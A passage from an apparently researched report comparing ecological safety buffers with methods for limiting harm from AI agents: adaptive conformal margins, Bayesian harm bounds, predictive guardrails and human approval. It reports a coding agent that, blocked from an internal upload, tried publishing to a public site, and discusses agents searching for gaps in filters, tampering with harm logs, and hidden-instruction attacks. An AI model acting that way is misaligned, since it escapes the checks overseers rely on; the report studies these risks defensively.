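| Simple task, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 (10) | 0.0 (22) |
| Simple task, disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 (14) | 2.0 (22) |
| Simple task, disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 (18) | 1.7 (26) |
| Simple task, both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 (18) | 2.4 (26) |
| CarGoal | 287 | 140 (435) | 36 (424) |

In the simple task, the adaptive filter used the fallback more often than the fixed one, so a higher fixed threshold might have done as well. In CarGoal, it used the fallback slightly less and had a quarter as many unsafe steps, which suggests that it switched at better moments. Lowering the accepted miss rate from 20 to 10 percent reduced unsafe steps to 20 per run, but also reduced the goals the car reached from 1.20 to 0.80 per run. Without a filter, the car reached 5.92 goals per run, so either filter reduced the number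 of goals reached by about 80 percent.

An "unsafe" step in these tests is one where the learned safety value was too low, whether or not the car hit anything. If the filter doesn't recognise an obstacle, the score doesn't reflect the danger either. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. It limits how often the filter overestimates safety by more than its margin, but they do not certify that the fallback policy is safe.

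### When the agent uses up its allowance

Suppose the shared service always fails above 800 requests per second. At a cap of 802.5, the agent causes an outage, and the cap drops to 755. The cap then rises by 2.5 a minute until it passes 800 again and the agent causes another outage, 20 minutes after the last one. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so the agent keeps causing outages at the full accepted rate, even though its records already contain enough information to set a safe cap.

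Overman and Bayati compared their method, which adjusts λ, with an older one that keeps λ fixed. A simulated agent crossed a grid where wildlife was dense in summer and sparse in winter, and its harm score counted the animals in the squares it entered. In a 70-step summer run, the adjusting agent scored 61 and the fixed one 88. In winter, the adjusting agent took more risks and scored 55 to the fixed one's 19, but it explored 36 squares while the fixed one explored 19.

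Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because the extra exploration earned more reward. Over longer runs with nearly equal violation rates, the adjusting agent earned a reward of 70 and the agent with the fixed penalty earned 62. But in the two short runs together, the adjusting agent did slightly more harm, 116 compared with 107. People who care about total harm might prefer the fixed penalty.

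Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study prediction intervals, which a similar rule widens after each miss. They prove that if the average error has to approach its target faster than 1/√*n* over *n* steps, any method must keep departing from the best steady policy, even when conditions never change. Shrinking the corrections over time reduces the swings in the margin, but the agent then reacts more slowly when conditions change.

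### Rare disasters

A 5 percent limit on average loss permits 50 steps of the worst possible harm in every 1,000. Choosing a much smaller *α* doesn't make the rule suitable for disasters. Suppose people would accept one disaster in a million steps, so *α* is one millionth. If the agent starts one full correction above λ_safe, the bound has no extra term. But each harmless step lowers λ by only a millionth of a correction, so the agent would take the fallback action for its first million steps. If it starts much lower, the first disaster can happen before λ has risen at all.

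Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and see it as a complement to monitoring each action for such risks.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, object that a rule that records only whether a failure occurred makes the same correction after a near miss as after a catastrophe. They make the correction proportional to severity, though it still comes only after the failure. If a catastrophe counts ten times as much as a mild failure, it raises λ in the earlier example by 4.975 instead of 0.475, and undoing that increase takes 199 harmless steps. They prove limits on both the frequency of violations and their average severity, and both were lower in their experiments than under the ordinary rule.

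*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) controls risk from the first deployment by using records from an older policy known to be safe. Suppose the old policy sends 900 requests per second in 1 percent of minutes and a new one would do so in 20 percent. Each record at that rate then counts 20 times in the estimate of the new policy's risk. The method caps this ratio of new to old frequency, starting with a low cap and raising it only as long as the estimated risk stays within the limit. A cap of 5 would allow the new policy to send 900 requests per second in roughly 5 percent of minutes.

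In one test on designing biological molecules, a moderate risk limit even improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs. The method assumes that the environment doesn't change, and it never allows an action that the old policy had no chance of taking. It also can't rule out disasters too rare to appear in the records.

### Late and missing reports

If reports of harm arrive up to *D* steps late, Overman and Bayati show that the bound on total loss grows by *D*. An agent that acts once a second and learns of any harm within an hour could therefore take up to 3,600 more harmful steps, which would add about 4 percentage points to its average loss per step after a day. With a four-year delay, as in the sage-grouse counts, an agent that made one decision a day could make about 1,460 harmful ones before the first report. The extra harm shrinks as a share of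 all steps the longer the agent runs, but that helps little if the harm is permanent.

Missing reports are worse if the system counts every step without a report as harmless. λ then settles where *reported* harm averages 5 percent, so if people report one harm in four, the true rate can reach 20 percent. If they report only one in 25, as may have happened with dicamba damage, an agent that did harm at every step would have a reported rate of 4 percent and appear to meet the 5 percent limit.

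Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the feedback mostly cancel out over time, but that errors in one direction can shift the average permanently. They list sparse reports and fallible judges among their method's limitations.

Random checks can correct for missing reports if the system leaves λ unchanged whenever it doesn't know the outcome. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adapts a similar rule, used for prediction intervals, to outcomes that are only sometimes visible. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes the usual correction, dividing each change by the probability of observing the outcome. If auditors check a random quarter of all steps, each harm they find raises λ by 1.9 instead of 0.475, and each harmless step they check lowers it by 0.1 instead of 0.025.

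*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) combines this correction with delays. Its system can follow only a few pending outcomes at once, as when a hospital has limited staff to check on former patients. The system chooses at random which outcomes to follow and gives more weight to those it observes. The number it needs to follow grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of total steps to the longest delay. For a million steps and delays of up to 1,000, it needs to follow on the order of seven outcomes at a time instead of 1,001. The proof covers sets of predictions, not an agent's actions.

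The correction works only if the probability of observing an outcome is known, is above zero and doesn't depend on whether harm occurred. If the shared service's logs tend to fail during outages, the weights will be wrong and the agent will take too much risk. Rare checks also produce large, abrupt corrections. If auditors checked one minute in a hundred and *η* stayed at 0.5, finding a single outage would raise λ by 47.5, enough to stop the agent for about a day.

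## A Bayesian upper bound on an action's probability of harm

An agent that widens its margin after each harm has to cause some harm first, which is unacceptable if that harm is a disaster. Another approach is to estimate the risk of each action in advance, while allowing for the possibility that the agent's model of the world is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail of this kind. The guardrail keeps many hypotheses about how the world works and calculates the probability that a proposed action will do harm under each one. It blocks the action if that probability is above a limit under any plausible hypothesis.

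Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead acts on its highest estimate of harm, it can't underestimate the risk, but a single member with an absurd theory could veto every action. The guardrail therefore excludes hypotheses that have too little support from the data.

### Bounds for independent and dependent data

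Each hypothesis *i* starts with a *prior weight* *p*(*i*), its probability before any data arrive. The prior weights add up to 1. Once there are data, Bayes' rule gives the hypothesis a new weight

*w*(*i*) = *p*(*i*) × *L*(*i*) / (sum of *p*(*j*) × *L*(*j*) over all hypotheses *j*)

where *L*(*i*) is the probability that hypothesis *i* gave to the data. Each hypothesis also gives *h*(*i*), the probability that the proposed action will do harm.

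Data are independent if every observation comes from the same conditions and earlier observations don't affect later ones. For such data, the guardrail finds the hypothesis *c* with the largest value of *w*(*i*) × *h*(*i*), which is both plausible and pessimistic. After enough observations,

*h*(true) ≤ *h*(*c*)

where *h*(true) is the probability of harm under the true hypothesis.

This works because the true hypothesis eventually gains most of the weight. Suppose it predicts that half of all queries to the shared service will be slow, while a rival predicts 90 percent. Each fast query multiplies the true hypothesis's weight relative to the rival's by 5, and each slow query multiplies it by 5/9. Fast and slow queries are equally common, so the true hypothesis typically gains a factor of 5 × 5/9 ≈ 2.8 on its rival with every two queries, and about 165 with every ten. Once the true hypothesis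 has the largest weight, another hypothesis can have a higher *w* × *h* only by predicting more harm. The proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because what it observes depends on what it has done. The true hypothesis may then never gain most of the posterior weight, for instance if the agent avoids the actions that would distinguish that hypothesis from the others. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on the weaker fact that the true hypothesis seldom loses much weight.

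The true hypothesis has at least a 95 percent chance of never falling below a twentieth of its prior weight, however long the agent runs. This is because 1 divided by its weight never rises on average, whatever the hypotheses are. For example, if the two hypotheses about slow queries have equal weights, this number starts at 2 and becomes 2.8 after a slow query or 1.2 after a fast one, so its average is still 2. A number that never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the chance were higher, an investor could buy at the start, sell at 20 times the price and make a profit on average.

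The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps hypothesis *i* if

*w*(*i*) ≥ *α* × (*w*(*i*) + the weights of all hypotheses ranked above it)

The caution parameter *α* lies between 0 and 1. A lower *α* is more cautious because it keeps more hypotheses. Let *δ* be the accepted chance that the bound ever fails. If *α* is less than *δ* × *p*(true), then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*h*(true) ≤ the largest *h*(*i*) among the hypotheses kept

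for every action and at every time.

### Three hypotheses about the shared service

Suppose the agent plans to send 900 requests per second for the next hour, and the operators accept a 10 percent chance of an outage. The agent has three hypotheses, which started with equal weights: the service has plenty of spare capacity, it is nearly full, or a backup is about to take up most of its capacity.

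| Hypothesis | Weight after the data | Chance of an outage | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | 75% | 1% | 0.75% |
| Nearly full | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Backup | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

The average chance of an outage is the sum of the last column, 6.25 percent, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. The rule for independent data selects the backup hypothesis, which has the largest product, and blocks the action because 90 percent is far above the limit. Under the rule for dependent data, the decision depends on *α*.

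| *α* | Hypotheses kept | Bound on harm | Decision | Chance that the bound ever fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Spare capacity | 1% | Allow | No guarantee |
| 0.1 | Spare capacity, nearly full | 5% | Allow | Up to 30% |
| 0.01 | All three | 90% | Block | Up to 3% |

At *α* = 0.1, the bound is lower than the average prediction because it excludes the backup hypothesis, which the average still includes. Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis is therefore more cautious than averaging only if *α* is low enough.

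The agent can sometimes rule out a hypothesis that makes harm likely without taking the risky action. Suppose the maintenance calendar would show a backup entry 90 percent of the time if a backup were planned, and 10 percent of the time under the other two hypotheses. If the agent checks the calendar and finds no entry, the weight of the backup hypothesis falls from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. At *α* = 0.01, the guardrail then drops that hypothesis, the bound on harm falls from 90 to 5 percent, and the agent may proceed.

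Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for dependent data, which is the largest *w* × *h* divided by *δ* × *p*(true). With *δ* = 5 percent, the bound in this example is 0.045/(0.05 × 1/3) = 2.7, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls. Each arm has ten features, each randomly on or off, which the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its paying features that are on, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and the agent treats each as a hypothesis with the same prior weight.

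If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. An episode also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

| Basis of the guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm | Almost none at strict limits, many at a 10% limit | Generally higher than with the average prediction |
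| Average prediction | None at strict limits, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Dependent-data bound, *α* near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions cut it |
| Dependent-data bound, *α* near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Independent-data bound | Few | Low |

Even the guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at a 10 percent limit, because the limit applied to each pull. If every pull has a 10 percent chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 93 percent. Keeping the chance of an explosion over the whole episode at 5 percent would require a limit of about 0.2 percent per pull.

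At intermediate values of *α*, the dependent-data bound performed much like the average prediction, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the bound. However, the setup favours the average prediction. The program drew each hidden list from the same prior that the agent used, so the average prediction is guaranteed to be correct when averaged over many episodes. A fairer test of the bound would give the agent a misleading prior.

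The researchers also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, a 95 percent guarantee requires *α* to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001. At larger values of *α*, the bound held far more often than the theory required, but it was usually too low for arms with a 50 percent chance of exploding. It held overall because of the less dangerous arms, so developers who checked only how often it held overall could miss its failures on the most dangerous actions.

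### A missing or improbable true hypothesis

The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list with a prior weight above zero. If it is missing, more data may not help. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 60 or 40 percent of the time. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the first hypothesis has 58 times the weight of the second. With more tosses, the agent will forever alternate between being almost certain of one false hypothesis and almost certain of the other. In the TGN1412 trial, the guardrail would have failed at any *α* if no hypothesis had included the difference between monkey and human cells.

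*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique from 2026, argues that developers can't check this assumption independently of the guarantee. To show that the list contains an accurate enough hypothesis for an agent that works in many domains, they would have to show that the agent's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The critique adds that the guarantee disappears as soon as the true hypothesis is missing, rather than weakening gradually as the hypotheses get worse. It presents this as remaining work, not as a refutation.

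The objection is strongest for general-purpose agents. On a narrow task, such as sending requests to one service, engineers can list the known causes of outages and test many of them. The bound can also hold without the true hypothesis, as long as the guardrail keeps one that predicts at least as much harm. But the proof guarantees only that the true hypothesis won't lose too much weight, and the guardrail will eventually drop a pessimistic substitute that fits the data badly.

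If the true hypothesis has a tiny prior weight, the guarantee requires a tiny *α*. With a million equally likely hypotheses and *δ* = 5 percent, *α* has to be below 0.00000005. The guardrail then keeps almost every hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out, and for any useful action, at least one of them will probably predict disaster. Developers who raise *α* to make the agent useful give up the guarantee.

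Large losses of weight can also be permanent. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 10 percent and assigns a 5 percent probability to an event, while the only other hypothesis assigns it 100 percent. If the event happens, the weight of the true hypothesis falls to about 0.6 percent. It stays there if the two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to everything the agent observes afterwards, even if they assign different probabilities of harm to an action the agent hasn't tried.

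### Harm and records of harm

Each hypothesis must assign a probability to harm as a yes-or-no event, so someone has to choose which event counts as harm. The data may come from a system that records harm, such as the shared service's outage log. As long as the log works, the agent can't tell from its observations whether harm means an outage or a *logged* outage. If the log fails, the data start to favour the second hypothesis, which is wrong. Under that hypothesis, an agent that disabled the log would appear harmless.

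Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. If *α* is low enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both hypotheses until the log first fails. It can then block the agent's first attempt to tamper with the log, provided that the correct definition of harm includes tampering from the start and the guardrail recognises actions that would lead to it.

### The remaining problems

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. One is how to avoid large overestimates of harm, since a simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Two computational problems are how to estimate the weights of the hypotheses and how to find the worst plausible hypothesis quickly enough to check each action. The dependent-data rule is especially hard to compute because it requires finding the set of hypotheses to keep, which is much harder than estimating the weights alone.

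A complete hypothesis about the world would also be too large to use, so the guardrail would ideally rely on bounds that require only a partial account of what could go wrong. It needs a way to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability, and it has to allow for errors in its own estimates, including any that the agent learns to exploit.

One proposal for the computational problems is to train neural networks to estimate the probabilities. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* argues that more computing power could make such a guardrail safer even without more data, because it brings the estimates closer to the correct weights. But when there are few data, even the correct weights can favour a false hypothesis, and more computing power can't replace the missing observations.

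### Follow-up work in 2026

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses excessive caution by giving the agent a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −*L* is possible, for some large *L*. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. The mentor takes over if the agent's predicted average future reward falls to −1 or below. With *L* = 99 and a reward of 1 otherwise, the mentor takes over when the agent sees at least a 2 percent chance of receiving the worst reward forever.

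The agent also learns by following one of its mentors for periods that start at random. The chance of starting one is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that if a simple program could recognise a kind of event, the agent's own choices won't trigger it until a mentor has. A mentor has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. The proofs require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, and the ideal agent can't run on any real computer.

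*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that would learn to approximate the correct probabilities of statements in ordinary language. Its guardrail averages over hypotheses instead of using the worst plausible one. It withholds an answer if releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by a set factor or more. With a factor of 2.7, the guardrail would let a risk of 1 percent rise to almost 2.7 percent, and a risk of 20 percent rise to about 40 percent. Many individually acceptable releases can also add up to a large risk, so developers have to check the total separately.

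The 2026 paper's safety proof addresses the risk that training produces a predictor whose many coordinated errors hide harm. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, so it doesn't replace the 2025 bound. Bengio and Richardson's group leaves efficient approximation and practical tests to future work. LawZero, the organisation developing the predictor, expects to use it as a guardrail for AI agents, but the papers on its research page don't include a test of the 2025 bound with neural networks.

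Other researchers have tested some of the abilities such a guardrail would need. In the three-hypothesis example, a model that gives those weights and outage probabilities should also answer 6.25 percent when asked directly for the chance of an outage. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven language models for this kind of consistency. The direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when the questions were reworded.

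A guardrail can treat a large inconsistency as a sign that an estimate is unreliable. For every model, the average error was at least twice as large for answers with large inconsistencies as for consistent answers. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, and GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average inconsistency on the log-odds scale that Potash used. The correct probabilities in the test were between 10 and 90 percent, so the results don't show how well models estimate the small risks that matter most for disasters.

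*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with guardrails that use a language model to predict each action's consequences and block actions that look unsafe. These guardrails rely on one prediction, not several competing hypotheses. The table gives scores without the guardrail, then with it. Safe success is the share of simulated household tasks that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

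| Model | Safety on office tasks | Completion of office tasks | Safe success at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 33.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 64.4 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.8 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 22.4% |

The guardrail improved safety on office tasks for all four models, but increased safe success on household tasks for only one. The predictors often missed risky actions, even when their overall accuracy looked good because most actions were harmless. They also did worse when predicting further ahead. Some of the safety gain remained when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider its actions, regardless of the prediction.

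With the guardrail, the models processed on average 6.3 times as much text on office tasks and 3.2 times as much on household tasks. A guardrail that needed a separate prediction from each of many hypotheses would require far more computation.

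## Which buffer methods carry over to AI agents

A guardrail on an AI agent, like a buffer around a nesting colony, limits behavior based on an uncertain estimate of harm. The table compares the six cases from ecology and regulation with the three methods for agents.

| Case | What people measured | How they set the margin | Uncertainty it covered | How it held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and walkers | Distance at which birds flee or become alert | High percentile of the distances | Variability between birds | Untested in the field for Latham's snipe |
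| Sage-grouse and gas wells | Males at leks | Fixed 0.4 km | None explicitly | Inadequate, as Walker and colleagues found |
| Killer whales and sonar | Noise level at which whales turn away | Limit at the median | None of the variability | Misses most responses in Tyack and Thomas's example |
| Dicamba | Harm to soybeans in trials | Distance that contains drift with 90% certainty | Variation in drift | Thousands of damage reports in 2021 |
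| Marine mammals and fish | Population size | Low percentile and recovery factor, or a chosen risk of overfishing | Random survey error and, for mammals, some bias | Mammal rule worked in Wade's simulations, but right whale deaths exceed the limit |
| TGN1412 | Highest dose that left monkeys unharmed | Division by 160 after converting for body size | Ordinary differences between species and people | All six men who received it became critically ill |
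| Learned harm estimates | Costs and collisions, mostly simulated | Extra caution where the estimate is uncertain | Estimator error in familiar conditions | Fewer violations, but often above the limit |
| Margins that adjust | Harm after each step | More caution after each harm | Unknown errors and changing conditions, on average | Close to target in text games |
| Bayesian bound | Probability of harm under each hypothesis | Worst plausible hypothesis | Which listed hypothesis is true | No clear gain over averaging on a simulated slot machine |

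Dicamba vapour and TGN1412 both caused harm by routes their safety margins didn't cover, so a buffer method carries over to an AI agent only if it covers the kind of uncertainty that agent faces.

### Methods that carry over

An early-warning endpoint gives an agent time to stop before it does serious harm. Alert distance is such an endpoint for birds, and slow responses can be one for the shared service. The warning has to come at a fairly predictable point before the harm. Hansen and colleagues ruled out alarm calls as a warning sign for Latham's snipe because the birds don't reliably call outside the breeding season. Even in species that do call, a bird may call at any point as a person approaches.

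An endpoint that responds late can hide much of the harm. The sage-grouse study recorded the loss of 62 percent of leks in gas fields between 1997 and 2005. But the Wildlife Management Institute's *Summit and new study results add to sage-grouse deliberations* reports that the number of birds there fell by 86 percent between 2000 and 2005. An agency that counted only active leks would have seen a smaller loss over a longer period. Response time is a similarly late endpoint for some servers, because it barely changes until just before they fail. Load tests can show whether it rises early enough to give warning.

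Setting the agent's limit at a low percentile of the estimated threshold is safer than setting it at the average, which leaves about half the cases unprotected. The observations used to estimate the threshold have to come from the conditions in which the agent will work, and they have to be unbiased, because a bias shifts the percentile along with the average.

Developers can also copy Wade's simulations, which tested a limit together with survey errors, delays and repeated decisions. For an agent, that means simulating the estimator, the limit and the fallback action as well as the agent. The simulation also has to include departures from the rules, such as missing logs, repeated requests and supervisors who approve actions without reading them.

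Staggered first exposure may suit software better than medicine, because copies of an agent are more alike than human volunteers are. If every copy has the same flaw, running one copy first can reveal it. This works only if the harm appears before the next copy starts and the first copy meets the situations that later ones will. For example, a first run on a quiet weekend reveals little about how the agent will handle a busy Monday morning.

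Wider margins for poorer data carry over to AI agents if someone judges data quality independently of the estimator. The Pacific council does this when it assigns larger errors to fish stocks with less data. An estimator's own confidence is a poor substitute for that judgment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a language model that sorted 120 software tools by what they could do, such as deleting files or spending money. In a test where a user had banned one category of action, the model failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in that category. Sending its low-confidence decisions to the user reduced this only to 11 percent, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Unnecessary interruptions rose from 4 to 7 percent.

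### Distances and classifier scores

Moving twice as far from a noisy machine in the open cuts the intensity of its sound to a quarter. Halving the maximum score a classifier permits, from 2 percent to 1 percent, has no such predictable effect. It makes an agent safer only if some of the newly blocked actions are harmful. Suppose a classifier gives a large but harmless download a score of 1.5 percent, and a short query that would lock the whole database a score of 0.5 percent. The stricter limit blocks the download and still allows the query.

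Dividing a score by ten therefore doesn't create a tenfold margin. Developers first have to check that higher scores go with more harm, especially near the limit, where harmful examples are scarce. They can often do better by putting the margin on something they can count, such as requests per second, files deleted or dollars spent, because the meaning of these quantities doesn't change when the classifier is retrained. A countable quantity isn't enough by itself, since the TGN1412 trial harmed volunteers at a dose measured exactly in milligrams.

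### Agents that find gaps

Unlike birds, the people a buffer restricts sometimes look for gaps in it. For example, companies drill sideways into federal gas from private land. An optimising agent is in the same position as these companies, but it can try far more ways around a buffer. As the earlier calculation with 100 harmful candidates showed, such a search can quickly defeat a filter that is usually right.

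Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the company's coding agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check, which reviews each command in place of the user, blocked the attempt.

In a separate test, the check blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands. If an agent tried three dangerous routes to the same goal and the check's errors were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 30 percent. With twenty routes, the chance would be 90 percent. The number of blocked attempts therefore also needs a limit. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

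Outside attackers also search for gaps, so the strength of a test depends on how well its attackers search. Anthropic commissioned a test in which attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read. They made ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the attackers had tuned their instructions against an older model, so they had not searched for weaknesses in the ones under test. Repeated attempts at the same scenario also aren't independent, so the sample-size rule should count scenarios rather than attempts. With 72 clean scenarios, it supports an upper limit of about 4 percent, ten times the limit that 720 independent trials would support.

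### One flaw in every copy

Individual birds and whales differ, but copies of an agent can all fail in the same way at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 percent chance of making an error on a given day. If the errors are independent, about ten copies will fail that day. If one shared flaw causes them all, there is a 1 percent chance each day that all 1,000 fail together. Both cases average ten failures a day, but the shared service might survive ten runaway agents and not 1,000.

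Average accuracy can hide this kind of flaw. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four closely related variants. A model passes a group only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but they passed only 85.8 percent of the groups on average.

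Each group requires at least eight correct answers. If errors were independent, a model with 97 percent accuracy would get eight in a row right 78 percent of the time. The models did better than that, which suggests that their errors cluster on particular questions. So if one copy of an agent fails in a situation, other copies will probably fail in it too. Developers should therefore test a harm estimator several times on slightly different versions of each situation, then report the share of situations that the estimator gets right every time.

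The 85.8 percent figure is not an estimate of how often an agent would misjudge a server, because Kelly and colleagues used single questions instead of tasks with many steps and chose starting questions that at least one of five models had already answered wrongly. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Errors could be more likely in a task with many steps because, as Rojas points out, small error rates compound. At 97 percent accuracy per step, an agent has slightly less than an even chance of completing 23 steps without an error.

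### When the fallback is to ask a person

An agent that isn't allowed to act on its own can ask a person for permission, but this offers no protection if the person approves the request without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

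The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6 percent. Anthropic was testing its own product. People guarding their own files might also be more careful than paid testers, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half.

Surveys suggest that the problem extends beyond one product. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse.

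Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent still often approved some type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

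Fewer requests may not be enough to restore attention. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 percent of the seven. Others first set their own rules, most of which told the assistant to ask. They received fewer requests, but when the assistant asked about one of the seven, they approved it 67 percent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because people who had banned a type of action never saw requests for it. Going beyond instructions also isn't always harmful, and every rule-setter who was asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call.

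The content of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

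A wider margin can make a human check less effective if it produces more approval requests. Suppose an agent attempts four dangerous actions in a session. A filter with a wide margin sends the user 200 requests, with the four dangerous ones spread evenly among them. At the rates in Anthropic's test, the user would stop about 0.3 of the four on average. A filter with a narrower margin that sent ten requests, including three of the dangerous ones, would let the fourth through, but the user would stop about 0.5 of the three on average. Both results are poor, so a person's approval shouldn't be the main safeguard against frequent risks.

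Human approval can still help with rare and important decisions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 percent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons other than safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approving every action is already proving hard to sustain, and lists alternatives such as reviewing plans in advance and flagging irreversible actions. It also warns that attackers may create approval fatigue or hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

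### A margin for the shared service

Suppose the operators of the shared service want to let five copies of the record-collecting agent run at once. They build a full duplicate of the service, including its database, and run 19 load tests on it, each recreating the conditions on a randomly chosen day. The numbers below are invented, but the steps would be the same for a real service.

| Step | Result | Basis |
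|---|---|---|
| Choose the endpoint | More than 1 request in 100 takes over two seconds | Judgement |
| Find the average threshold | 900 requests per second | Data |
| Take the lowest of the 19 results | 730 requests per second | Data, with judgement about the accepted risk |
| Subtract other users' peak traffic, with retries | 730 − 480 = 250 | Data |
| Divide among five agents | 50 each | Judgement |
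| Start slowly | One agent at 10, then 25, then 50 | Judgement |
| Set a stop rule | All agents stop at 5 slow requests in 100 | Judgement, which the tests can check |

Slow responses are a better endpoint than an outage because the agents can still back off once responses slow down. On a new day, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the service will slow down at a load below the lowest of 19 results. If total load reached 730 every day, users would have a slow day about once every three weeks. Operators might accept slow responses that often, but not outages, so they have to choose the endpoint and the accepted risk together.

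The tests measure total load, so the agents can use only the capacity that other people leave. In the logs, other traffic peaks at 400 requests per second, and retries raised it by a fifth during earlier slow periods, which gives 480. Uncertainty about the threshold reduces the capacity available to the agents by 170 requests per second, the gap between 900 and 730, while other people's traffic reduces it by 480.

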